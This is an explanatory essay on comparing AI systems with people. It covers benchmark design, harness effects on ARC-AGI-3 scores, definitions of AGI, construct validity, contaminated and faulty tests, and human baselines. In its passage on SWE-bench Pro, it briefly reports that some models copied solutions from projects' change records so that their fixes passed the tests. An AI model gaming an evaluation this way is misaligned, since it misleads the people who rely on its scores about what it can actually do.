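# Measuring and Forecasting Machine Capability Relative to Human Capability

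## What is being compared when a machine is compared with a person?

People have compared machines with themselves since the early days of artificial intelligence (AI), partly out of curiosity and partly because decisions depend on the results. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists two uses for these comparisons, finding out when a machine can take over tasks that people now do and informing the public about risks. To make the comparison, researchers give people and AI systems the same tasks, score both, and infer what each could do beyond the test. Forecasters then extrapolate from a series of these measurements. A claim that AI has reached "human level" is only as clear as the comparison it rests on, and Romero and colleagues point out that the claim can change with the choice of test and people.

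Most comparisons use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A *human baseline* is the measured result of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The machine side usually consists of a model, the trained program itself, inside a *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks saturated. It distinguishes saturation from reaching human level. A benchmark on which the leading models all beat people can still rank those models until their scores cluster near the maximum.

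### The parts of a comparison

A comparison has five parts:

- the task;
- the people, who might be average adults, experts, a team, or any of these with their usual tools;
- the machine, meaning a particular model in a particular harness, with a set number of attempts and a limit on spending;
- the criterion of success;
- the time and money that each side may use.

In an invented example, a small shop's accounts contain 400 entries, 20 of them wrong, and the task is to find the wrong ones. A bookkeeper works for four hours and finds 14. A language model (a program trained on text to produce text) reads the accounts once and finds 11, so the bookkeeper wins. Each later row of the table changes one choice in this comparison, keeps the rest the same, and reverses the result.

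| Choice | Person's score | Machine's score | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: bookkeeper, four hours; model, one attempt | 14 | 11 | Person |
| Task: all the errors are slips of arithmetic | 15 | 19 | Machine |
| People: an adult with no training in accounts | 6 | 11 | Machine |
| Machine: a harness with a spreadsheet program, and five attempts pooled | 14 | 17 | Machine |
| Criterion: one point off for each false alarm (bookkeeper 9, model 2) | 5 | 9 | Machine |
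| Time: half an hour | 5 | 11 | Machine |
| Money: $10 a side, with the bookkeeper earning $40 an hour | 3 | 11 | Machine |

The result can reverse again if the model is compared with a team. Three bookkeepers working together might find 19 errors, more than the model finds even with its spreadsheet.

The same is true of real comparisons. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered about forty strong mathematics students and subject experts in eight teams. Each team had four and a half hours and internet access to work on 23 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini, a model now long superseded, solved 22% of the problems and the average team solved 19%, but 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. The model did better than the average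 team and worse than the eight teams combined. Epoch AI considered neither human figure quite right. No team had an expert in every field, which lowers the average, while combining the teams gives people eight tries at each problem and the model only one. The gap between 22% and 19% is also less than one problem out of 23.

The people in a comparison may use tools, which by 2026 include AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build software agents, let its two human participants use an AI coding assistant for about four hours per task. The tested system still trailed the stronger human attempt on most tasks, but a person and a model had produced that attempt together. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement, gives experts and AI systems the same coding model, computing budget and clock time, but does not let the experts use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.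 *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses two references, an expert alone and an expert with AI, and treats the first as primary because the second depends on which model assists the expert.

The harness a model runs in can by itself decide how the model compares with people. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In September 2026 its maker, ARC Prize, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The news site TNW then found, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the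 model*, that a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had mixed the two harnesses. When both models use the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%.

The human score on ARC-AGI-3 varies just as much with the criterion of success, so "human level" can mean 100% or about 48%. ARC Prize states that people can solve every game. Its efficiency score, however, counts the actions taken on each level and compares them with the median for testers who completed that level, excluding those who failed. OpenAI (2026), in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on this measure.

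Even the human's cost can be calculated in different ways. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. It also calculated that the electricity to power a brain for the session would cost 0.6 cents. An employer would care about the wage. The energy figure suits a question about physical efficiency, but then the machine should also be measured by its electricity use rather than its bill, which covers many other expenses.

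### Performance and capability

Each of these figures records a *performance*, which is what a system or person did on a given test under given conditions. *Capability* is what a system or person can do across a stated range of tasks and conditions, and researchers can only infer it from performance. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, by the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), explains how that inference goes wrong. Firestone took the term *competence* from linguistics, where it means the knowledge or internal capacity behind behaviour. Competence is narrower than capability, which also covers what a system can do with its tools. A native speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the verb. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in experiments they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that poor motor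 control had hidden what they knew.

Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar.

Firestone asked for "species-fair" comparisons, which put people and machines under the same constraints or, where that is impossible, adapt the test to each. He used examples from image recognition to ask whether machines see as people do. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice can make a network label a cat as a dog. One team designed changes that caused such errors in networks whose input passed through a model of the human retina. These altered pictures looked doglike to people too, and people who saw them briefly made the same mistake.

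Some image-recognition networks, which must choose from a fixed list of labels, confidently label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". A person free to answer in their own words would describe bars and swirls. When Firestone and a colleague had people choose from the same labels, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. The test format can therefore lead a person to give an answer that looks foolish.

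The test setup can lower a machine's score, as it recently did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped older moves as the record grew. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Human testers could remember their plans between moves, so the lower score reflects a constraint that applied only to the model. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its models, but ARC Prize also found a large effect of this kind in later runs with Astra.

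ARC Prize still reports results from the Standard harness, because that harness treats every developer's model alike and because ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage under those conditions. The disagreement is over whether keeping track of one's own thinking is part of the ability being tested or a precondition for showing it. Extra tools can instead give the machine an advantage over people. In another set-up, Astra could write and run code, which the human testers could not, and ARC Prize advised reading that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

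*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, favors testing the whole system with its built-in tools, since that is what people will use. It concedes that a model then seems to become more intelligent when its harness improves, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. For the comparison, it proposes recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and giving them the same instructions, answer format and access to tools as the system.

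A difference that persists under fair testing deserves more weight. Firestone gives the example of a study in which nine image networks could not reliably judge whether two simple shapes were the same. People and machines had the same answer options, and sharper eyesight could not explain the human advantage. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network stayed near chance after a million. The reasoning still applies to current models, although the result itself does not carry over because the networks were older. The reasoning has limits even in vision research, where it is still unclear, according to *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, how many of the reported differences come from unfair tests.

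Comparisons can be biased against machines or in their favour. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging other minds against an inflated view of human competence. In language research, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found that popular tests either favoured the systems or made the comparison unfair in other ways, and concluded that the evidence did not show that either machines or humans were better.

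### What kind of number a score is

Whether it makes sense to subtract or divide the scores of a machine and a person depends on the scale. Positions in a race form an *ordinal* scale, on which only order has meaning, so the winner may have led by a second or by an hour. Celsius temperature is an *interval* scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10, because the zero is a convention. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 50 and 68, and 68 is not twice 50. Length is a *ratio* scale with a true zero, so a plank twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* states the general principle that science has little use for claims whose truth changes with the choice of scale.

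The classification comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, and the table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists raw scores as ordinal, along with the hardness of minerals. A test-taker with 80 right answers has twice as many as one with 40, but this does not show twice the ability, because the second 40 questions may be far harder than the first.

Romero and colleagues try to build a better scale from how few people can solve each item. With a base of 10, each step up in level means that a tenth as many people in the world could solve the item. They call this a ratio scale, though "twice as capable" probably has no definite meaning on it. The worldwide figures are also estimates, which a language model extrapolates from smaller human samples.

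### One person, or everyone

All these baselines compare machines with individuals or small teams. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, call this a category error. They argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. A scientist depends on shared methods, peer review and a language refined over thousands of years, and groups can outperform their best members. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) takes a similar view from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that the unit of adaptive intelligence is a "collective brain" that builds up knowledge across generations.

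This description of people is hard to dispute, but it weakens the comparison less than its proponents suppose, because machine capability is cumulative too. Language models learn from text written by a great many people, and *Amplifying Human Creativity and Problem Solving with AI Through Generative Collective Intelligence* (2025) adopts a description of AI as a "cultural and social technology" for using what others have accumulated. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also assume that AI systems process information in isolation, but Burnell and colleagues note that a modern system may call on other AI systems.

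The objection is stronger where it concerns diversity. When people err in different directions, pooling their answers cancels some of the errors. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models give more uniform answers than human populations do. If so, pooling answers from a hundred copies of a model may help less than pooling answers from a hundred people, and a test of individuals would miss this difference.

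The right comparator depends on the question. An employer thinking of replacing a worker needs a comparison with people who do that job, with their normal tools, hours and pay. A risk assessment needs to compare what someone who might misuse the system could do with it and without it. Small differences between the human test and the AI test matter there, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, calls for developers to disclose any. A psychologist studying minds needs to compare the machine with individuals under matched constraints, as Firestone argued. Only a claim about replacing a whole institution, such as science, requires a comparison with people collectively, and "everyone with their tools" then already includes the machines. In *Position: AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) prefer to evaluate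 people and AI working together, which suits a buyer who plans to use the system alongside existing staff.

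## How has overall capability been defined?

Claims about "human-level" AI usually concern ability across many kinds of task. A machine with that ability is commonly called *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper for systems that rival the human brain and could be used almost anywhere that human intelligence is needed. According to Burnell and colleagues, the AI researcher Shane Legg coined it again independently in 2001. Researchers have since proposed several definitions, and much of the disagreement between them is about which tasks count and how much weight each should get.

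### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that could apply to a person, a fly or a computer program. An IQ score would not do, because it only places someone relative to a group of people, and some machines might outperform any such group many times over. Legg and Hutter instead took intelligence to be an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

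Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- Υ(π), the result, is the universal intelligence of the agent π. The agent is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum Σ runs over all environments whose behaviour a computer could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
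- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about one millionth.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. For example, an intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. If simple environments carry more weight, agents that look for simple patterns will do better on average.

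The measure ranks some simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, would score very low because chess is only one fairly complex environment among many. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off would score higher because it would gain a little in almost every environment. But Legg and Hutter could not say how a person would score. Human brains are specialised for human senses, so they thought people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

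Nobody can calculate the Legg–Hutter score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. The definition is still used as a theoretical ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, treats progress in AI as a rise in a hypothetical Legg–Hutter score.

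A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. In theory, this *reference machine* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter noted that switching reference machines lengthens the shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable machines. The extra bits hardly matter in a description a million bits long, but in their formula ten extra bits cut an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand, which can be enough to change a ranking.

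Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much the choice of reference machine can affect scores, using a slightly wider version of the measure. AIXI is a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They described an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. If a different reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999. They also proved that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, one can choose a reference machine that brings its score arbitrarily close to the top score.

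Leike and Hutter agreed that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. One could require that a familiar computer can simulate the machine with a short program, but then which machines count as natural depends on the choice of familiar computer. An earlier attempt to derive a natural machine mathematically failed. Others object to the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

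### Efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given a system's prior knowledge and experience. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument that skill alone does not count as intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. Similarly, Legg and Hutter observed that if the rules of chess changed, the champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while the chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

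Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. They would score equally on a test of skill, but by Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent, unless it had a head start. If its developer had already trained it on a nearly identical game, learning this one in 50 games would be much weaker evidence of intelligence.

That head start is hard to measure. People are born with evolved abilities, and a language model has read so much text that it may be unclear which parts of a task are new to it. Chollet responded by building a test from unfamiliar puzzles, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. Even with a good measure of learning, an overall score would need a list of skills to learn and a weight for each. The definition is also less useful to someone who only wants a job done, such as a translation agency that needs good translations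 regardless of how many examples the system learned from.

### Levels of AGI

Other definitions compare systems directly with people. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, classify systems by how well they perform and how general they are. The performance levels are:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
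| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A system at any of these levels can be narrow or general. Deep Blue is a narrow Virtuoso, as is AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. A general system must meet its level's threshold on most tasks, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that systems from about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI" on this scheme. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they also object to dividing generality into just two classes, and that they propose five levels based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how diverse those tasks are.

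More levels would give a finer description, but someone would still have to draw up the list of tasks. A system might perform at the 95th percentile on 60% of the listed tasks and at the 20th percentile on the rest, which puts it at Expert level on most tasks. If someone divides its weak tasks more finely, so that they make up 60% of the list, the same system no longer counts even as Competent.

Percentiles also put any two systems that outperform all people at the same level, however different the systems are. Legg, who co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, had made a similar objection to IQ scores in 2007.

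Burnell and colleagues also use percentiles but don't assign an overall level. Their framework divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). They propose a profile showing where a system ranks among a sample of people on each faculty. A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work. The profiles they have published so far describe hypothetical systems, and they say several faculties still lack good tests. With a profile, researchers don't have to decide how much attention should count relative to learning, but they would still have to combine results from many tasks into a score for each faculty.

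### Ten domains from human psychology

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, did produce a total. By their definition, a system counts as AGI once its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They based their tests on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each of ten domains contributes up to 10 percentage points to the total, and 100% means AGI. They reported these scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

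| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for long-term memory storage mean neither model could keep what it learned from recent experience, such as the plot of a film from last weekend. Developers partly compensate by giving models very long inputs, just as they use search tools to make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they hide a weakness. Burnell and colleagues, who would test a whole system with its built-in tools, could credit the same workaround if it succeeded.

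*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that when a definition uses an established theory of human abilities, nobody can quietly drop a domain after seeing a system fail, because earlier psychological research fixed the structure. It distinguishes the theory's independent origin from later choices about how to adapt the tests to AI and how to weight them. For example, the theory does not determine whether hearing matters as much as reasoning.

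Tests that work for people can also mislead when a machine takes them. Legg and Hutter warned that human intelligence tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker is more than a collection of special-purpose algorithms for common test questions. This is safe to assume of a person, but a computer could earn a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless outside the test. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by specifying tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and by advising testers to rephrase items. However, their approach requires human graders, who may arrive at different totals.

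Hendrycks and colleagues write that equal weights are one reasonable choice among many, and that a total score can conceal a critical failure. An AI that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total.

Part of the problem is that the total is an arithmetic mean, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes, so a strong domain can make up for a missing one. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, does not allow this. It would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 an overall score of zero because they score zero on memory. That seems too harsh for models that many people already found useful, but it shows how much the overall score depends on how the domain scores are combined.

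### Economic definitions

Economic definitions take their tasks from the labour market. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is closer to what employers and governments want to know than a test of working memory, and wages seem to provide ready-made weights for the tasks.

"Most" work could mean most workers or most pay. Imagine an economy with 70 clerks who earn $30,000 a year and 30 surgeons who earn $200,000. A system that outperforms every clerk and no surgeon has overtaken people in 70% of the jobs, but those jobs account for only 26% of the pay. Automation can also change wages. If machines make clerical work very cheap, that work becomes a smaller share of the economy's value, and the machines' achievement counts for less. Weighting by pay also leaves out unpaid work, such as looking after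 a parent.

OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered another economic test, which is whether an AI can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone have earned billions without being generally intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. An AI could match an educated adult on every cognitive test and still cost too much to replace anyone. *Levels of AGI* also separates ability from use, since one of its principles, as listed by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is to focus on potential rather than deployment.

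### Strange intelligence and the choice of weights

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), argues that searching for one overall quantity is a mistake. It describes intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to divide them into types and weight them. If one model of general intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, there will always be another model that is about equally plausible and gives a very different score.

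Defining overall capability by a human standard favours whatever our species happens to do well. Humans learn language easily but are slow at arithmetic and poor at abstract logic. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes should not be the standard instead. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unfamiliar to us, sometimes within a single domain.

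They conclude that an absurd mistake does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not show that people lack it. They also conclude that a high score on an IQ test does not show that a machine has broad ability, since the link between IQ scores and other abilities holds, at best, for humans. Their argument also applies to forecasts that intelligence will grow exponentially, because a graph of that growth needs a single quantity on its vertical axis, and they argue that any such quantity would be arbitrary.

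This is a good argument against treating any number as *the* amount of intelligence a system has, but a much weaker one against using a weighted average for a stated purpose. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that general intelligence is relative to the goals and environments of interest, and a person with a definite purpose can say which those are. A consumer price index works similarly. There is no naturally correct weight for bread against rent, but statisticians can base the weights on what households spend, and the index is then informative about households with similar spending.

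Which system ranks higher can depend on the purpose. In an invented example, system A scores 90 in mathematics, 80 in writing and 10 in remembering earlier sessions, while system B scores 50, 70 and 75.

| Purpose | Weights: mathematics / writing / memory | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Equal | 60 | 65 |
| Checking engineering calculations | 60% / 20% / 20% | 72 | 59 |
| Personal assistant | 20% / 40% / 40% | 54 | 68 |

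If writing keeps its 20% weight and mathematics and memory share the rest, the two systems have equal overall scores when mathematics has a weight of about 48%. An engineering firm and a busy executive can therefore disagree about which system is better, and both be right for their own needs.

Even with equal weights, the result depends on how the abilities are divided. If mathematics is split into algebra and geometry, each system keeps its mathematics score in both, and the four abilities are weighted equally, then A averages 67.5 and B about 61, so A takes the lead although neither system has changed. The ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues are open to the same objection, because three of them concern memory. Merging those three into one and weighting the eight resulting domains equally would raise GPT-5 from 57% to about 65%, but GPT-4 only from 27% to about 29%.

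Some rankings don't depend on the weights. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no choice of weights puts GPT-4 ahead. The weights do change the size of the gap, which ranges from zero if only memory storage counts to 70 percentage points if only on-the-spot reasoning counts. Weights matter less if test scores are correlated, that is, if systems good at one thing tend to be good at everything else.

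No weighted average is adequate for some purposes, because a job may need several abilities at once. A lawyer who wants an assistant to follow a case for months cannot use System A, which scores 10 for memory, however good its mathematics and writing are. She should first set a minimum score for memory, then compare the averages of the systems that meet it.

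## What makes a test of machines against people fair?

After someone chooses the abilities that matter for a purpose, the test still has to measure those abilities and not something else. Psychologists call this *construct validity*, the degree to which a score supports the claim people draw from it. They developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to AI in *Measuring what Matters*. Twenty-nine experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences and found weaknesses in almost all of them. The review excludes benchmarks published after 2024 and those that companies released without peer review. When two experts coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the review's percentages are approximate.

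### From an ability to a set of questions

A benchmark's designers first have to define what they want to measure. About 78% of the benchmarks included a definition, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as harmlessness. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems that its makers presented as a way to probe informal reasoning. A model has to understand the problem, plan the steps and do the arithmetic correctly, and one can't tell from a wrong answer which part failed.

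GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator to prevent arithmetic errors. A model that reasons equally well may therefore score lower if it is tested without one. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with an expression such as 3 × 14 + 5 and having the scoring program calculate the result. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but think that using it to support claims about logical reasoning in general needs more argument.

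The questions also have to represent everything the claim covers. AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers. Designers often use whatever questions are at hand. Readily available datasets supplied all the questions for 12% of the benchmarks and some of the questions for another 27%. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

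Designers can check a finished test by comparing its scores with those from other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two criteria that psychologists have used since the 1950s. Models that do well on one test of mathematical reasoning should tend to do well on others (*convergent validity*), and their scores should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). If scores on a mathematics test correlate as strongly with reading scores as with other mathematics scores, the test may actually be measuring reading.

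### Faulty questions

A test with a clear definition and realistic tasks can still mark correct answers wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems, each with automatic tests that check whether a model's fix works. OpenAI assembled it in 2024 because the original SWE-bench contained vague instructions and tests that rejected correct fixes. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

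SWE-bench Verified still contains many faulty problems. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16% of the whole benchmark. The error rate among the other 362 problems is probably lower, because problems whose tests reject correct fixes tend to go unsolved, as hard problems do, and so were more likely to be audited. As models solve more of the sound problems, the faulty ones make up a larger share of those left unsolved, and a lead of a few points near the top may have little to do with programming skill.

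OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too, judged about 30% of the tasks broken and withdrew its recommendation. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. In some tasks, a fix passes only if it uses the class names (labels for parts of a program) that the original programmers chose, even though the instructions don't include them.

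These figures are hard to reconcile with the scores. If 30% of the public tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3% of them all, it must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the faults may be mild. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test after it found some models copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A copied solution passes even a test so narrow that it rejects other correct solutions, so faulty questions can change the ranking of models as well as lower their scores. Even when the tests are sound, a project's maintainers would reject some of the fixes that pass.

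### Leaked answers

A model may have seen the questions before. Language models learn from text on the internet, where benchmark questions and answers circulate, so developers can contaminate a test without meaning to. Models do significantly worse on newly written problems similar to those in GSM8K than on the originals, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. They recommend keeping some questions secret and adding a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters that helps developers find the test in their training data and remove it.

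Keeping the test puzzles secret did not fully protect ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), the predecessors of ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. ARC Prize had more than 400 untrained people try ARC-AGI-2 to make sure that people could solve every puzzle, and kept the official test set private. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer can still prepare a model for the private puzzles. The model invents puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of rounds, the model has practised on puzzles very like the private ones, even though nobody has leaked any.

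ARC Prize believes this happened, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used green for the number 3 and magenta for 6, as ARC's puzzles do, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This is good evidence that the model had learned the format, but it does not show how much of its score came from practice.

ARC Prize published only 25 ARC-AGI-3 games and kept 110 private. It made the private games harder than the public ones, with mostly different rules. Some risk of a leak remains, because ARC Prize has to send 55 of the private games to outside companies' servers to test commercial models.

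A test about future events avoids the problem, since nobody yet has the answers. ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, asks models to forecast events and compares them with the public and with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests. But its questions expire, so later models have answered different questions from those in the original human baseline, which dates from 2024. Unless superforecasters answer each new set too, a claim that a model has caught up with them depends on a statistical correction for how hard each set was.

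### Test conditions and chance

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from different harnesses, but also from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize's full results make it possible to separate the two:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
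| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness makes a difference of 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. TNW noticed that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

Whether the test is saturated depends on the harness too. In the Provider Adapter harness, all six settings score between 96.7% and 99.9%, so the test barely distinguishes between them. In the Standard harness, their scores on the same games are spread over 45 points. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%.

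A harness can also supply knowledge specific to the games it was built for. Before the launch, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses for three of the public games and then tested them on the others. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success with a specially engineered harness does not carry over to unfamiliar games, and the official ranking is meant to discount such gains. The Provider Adapter differs because it uses general-purpose memory features that OpenAI also offers its customers.

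Even under fixed conditions, some of a score is luck. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with a margin of error or a statistical test. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80% on 500 questions, this is 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. With 50 questions, the range is about 69% to 91%, so another model's score of 75% would not show that it was worse. Comparing two models question by question usually gives a narrower margin. These margins don't account for broken or leaked questions, and a larger sample doesn't fix those problems.

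### The people in the baseline

Only about a third of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues included a human baseline. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found that common faults in human baselines included small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models answering different sets of questions, and results without a margin of error. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* would make some of these faults visible by asking developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. It asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why and give some other point of reference.

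The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 is better documented than most. *ARC-AGI-3* describes 486 members of the public, none chosen for special skills, who came to a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize paid them $5 for each game they completed, on top of their fee. They had about 20 minutes per game, with a hard limit of 30.

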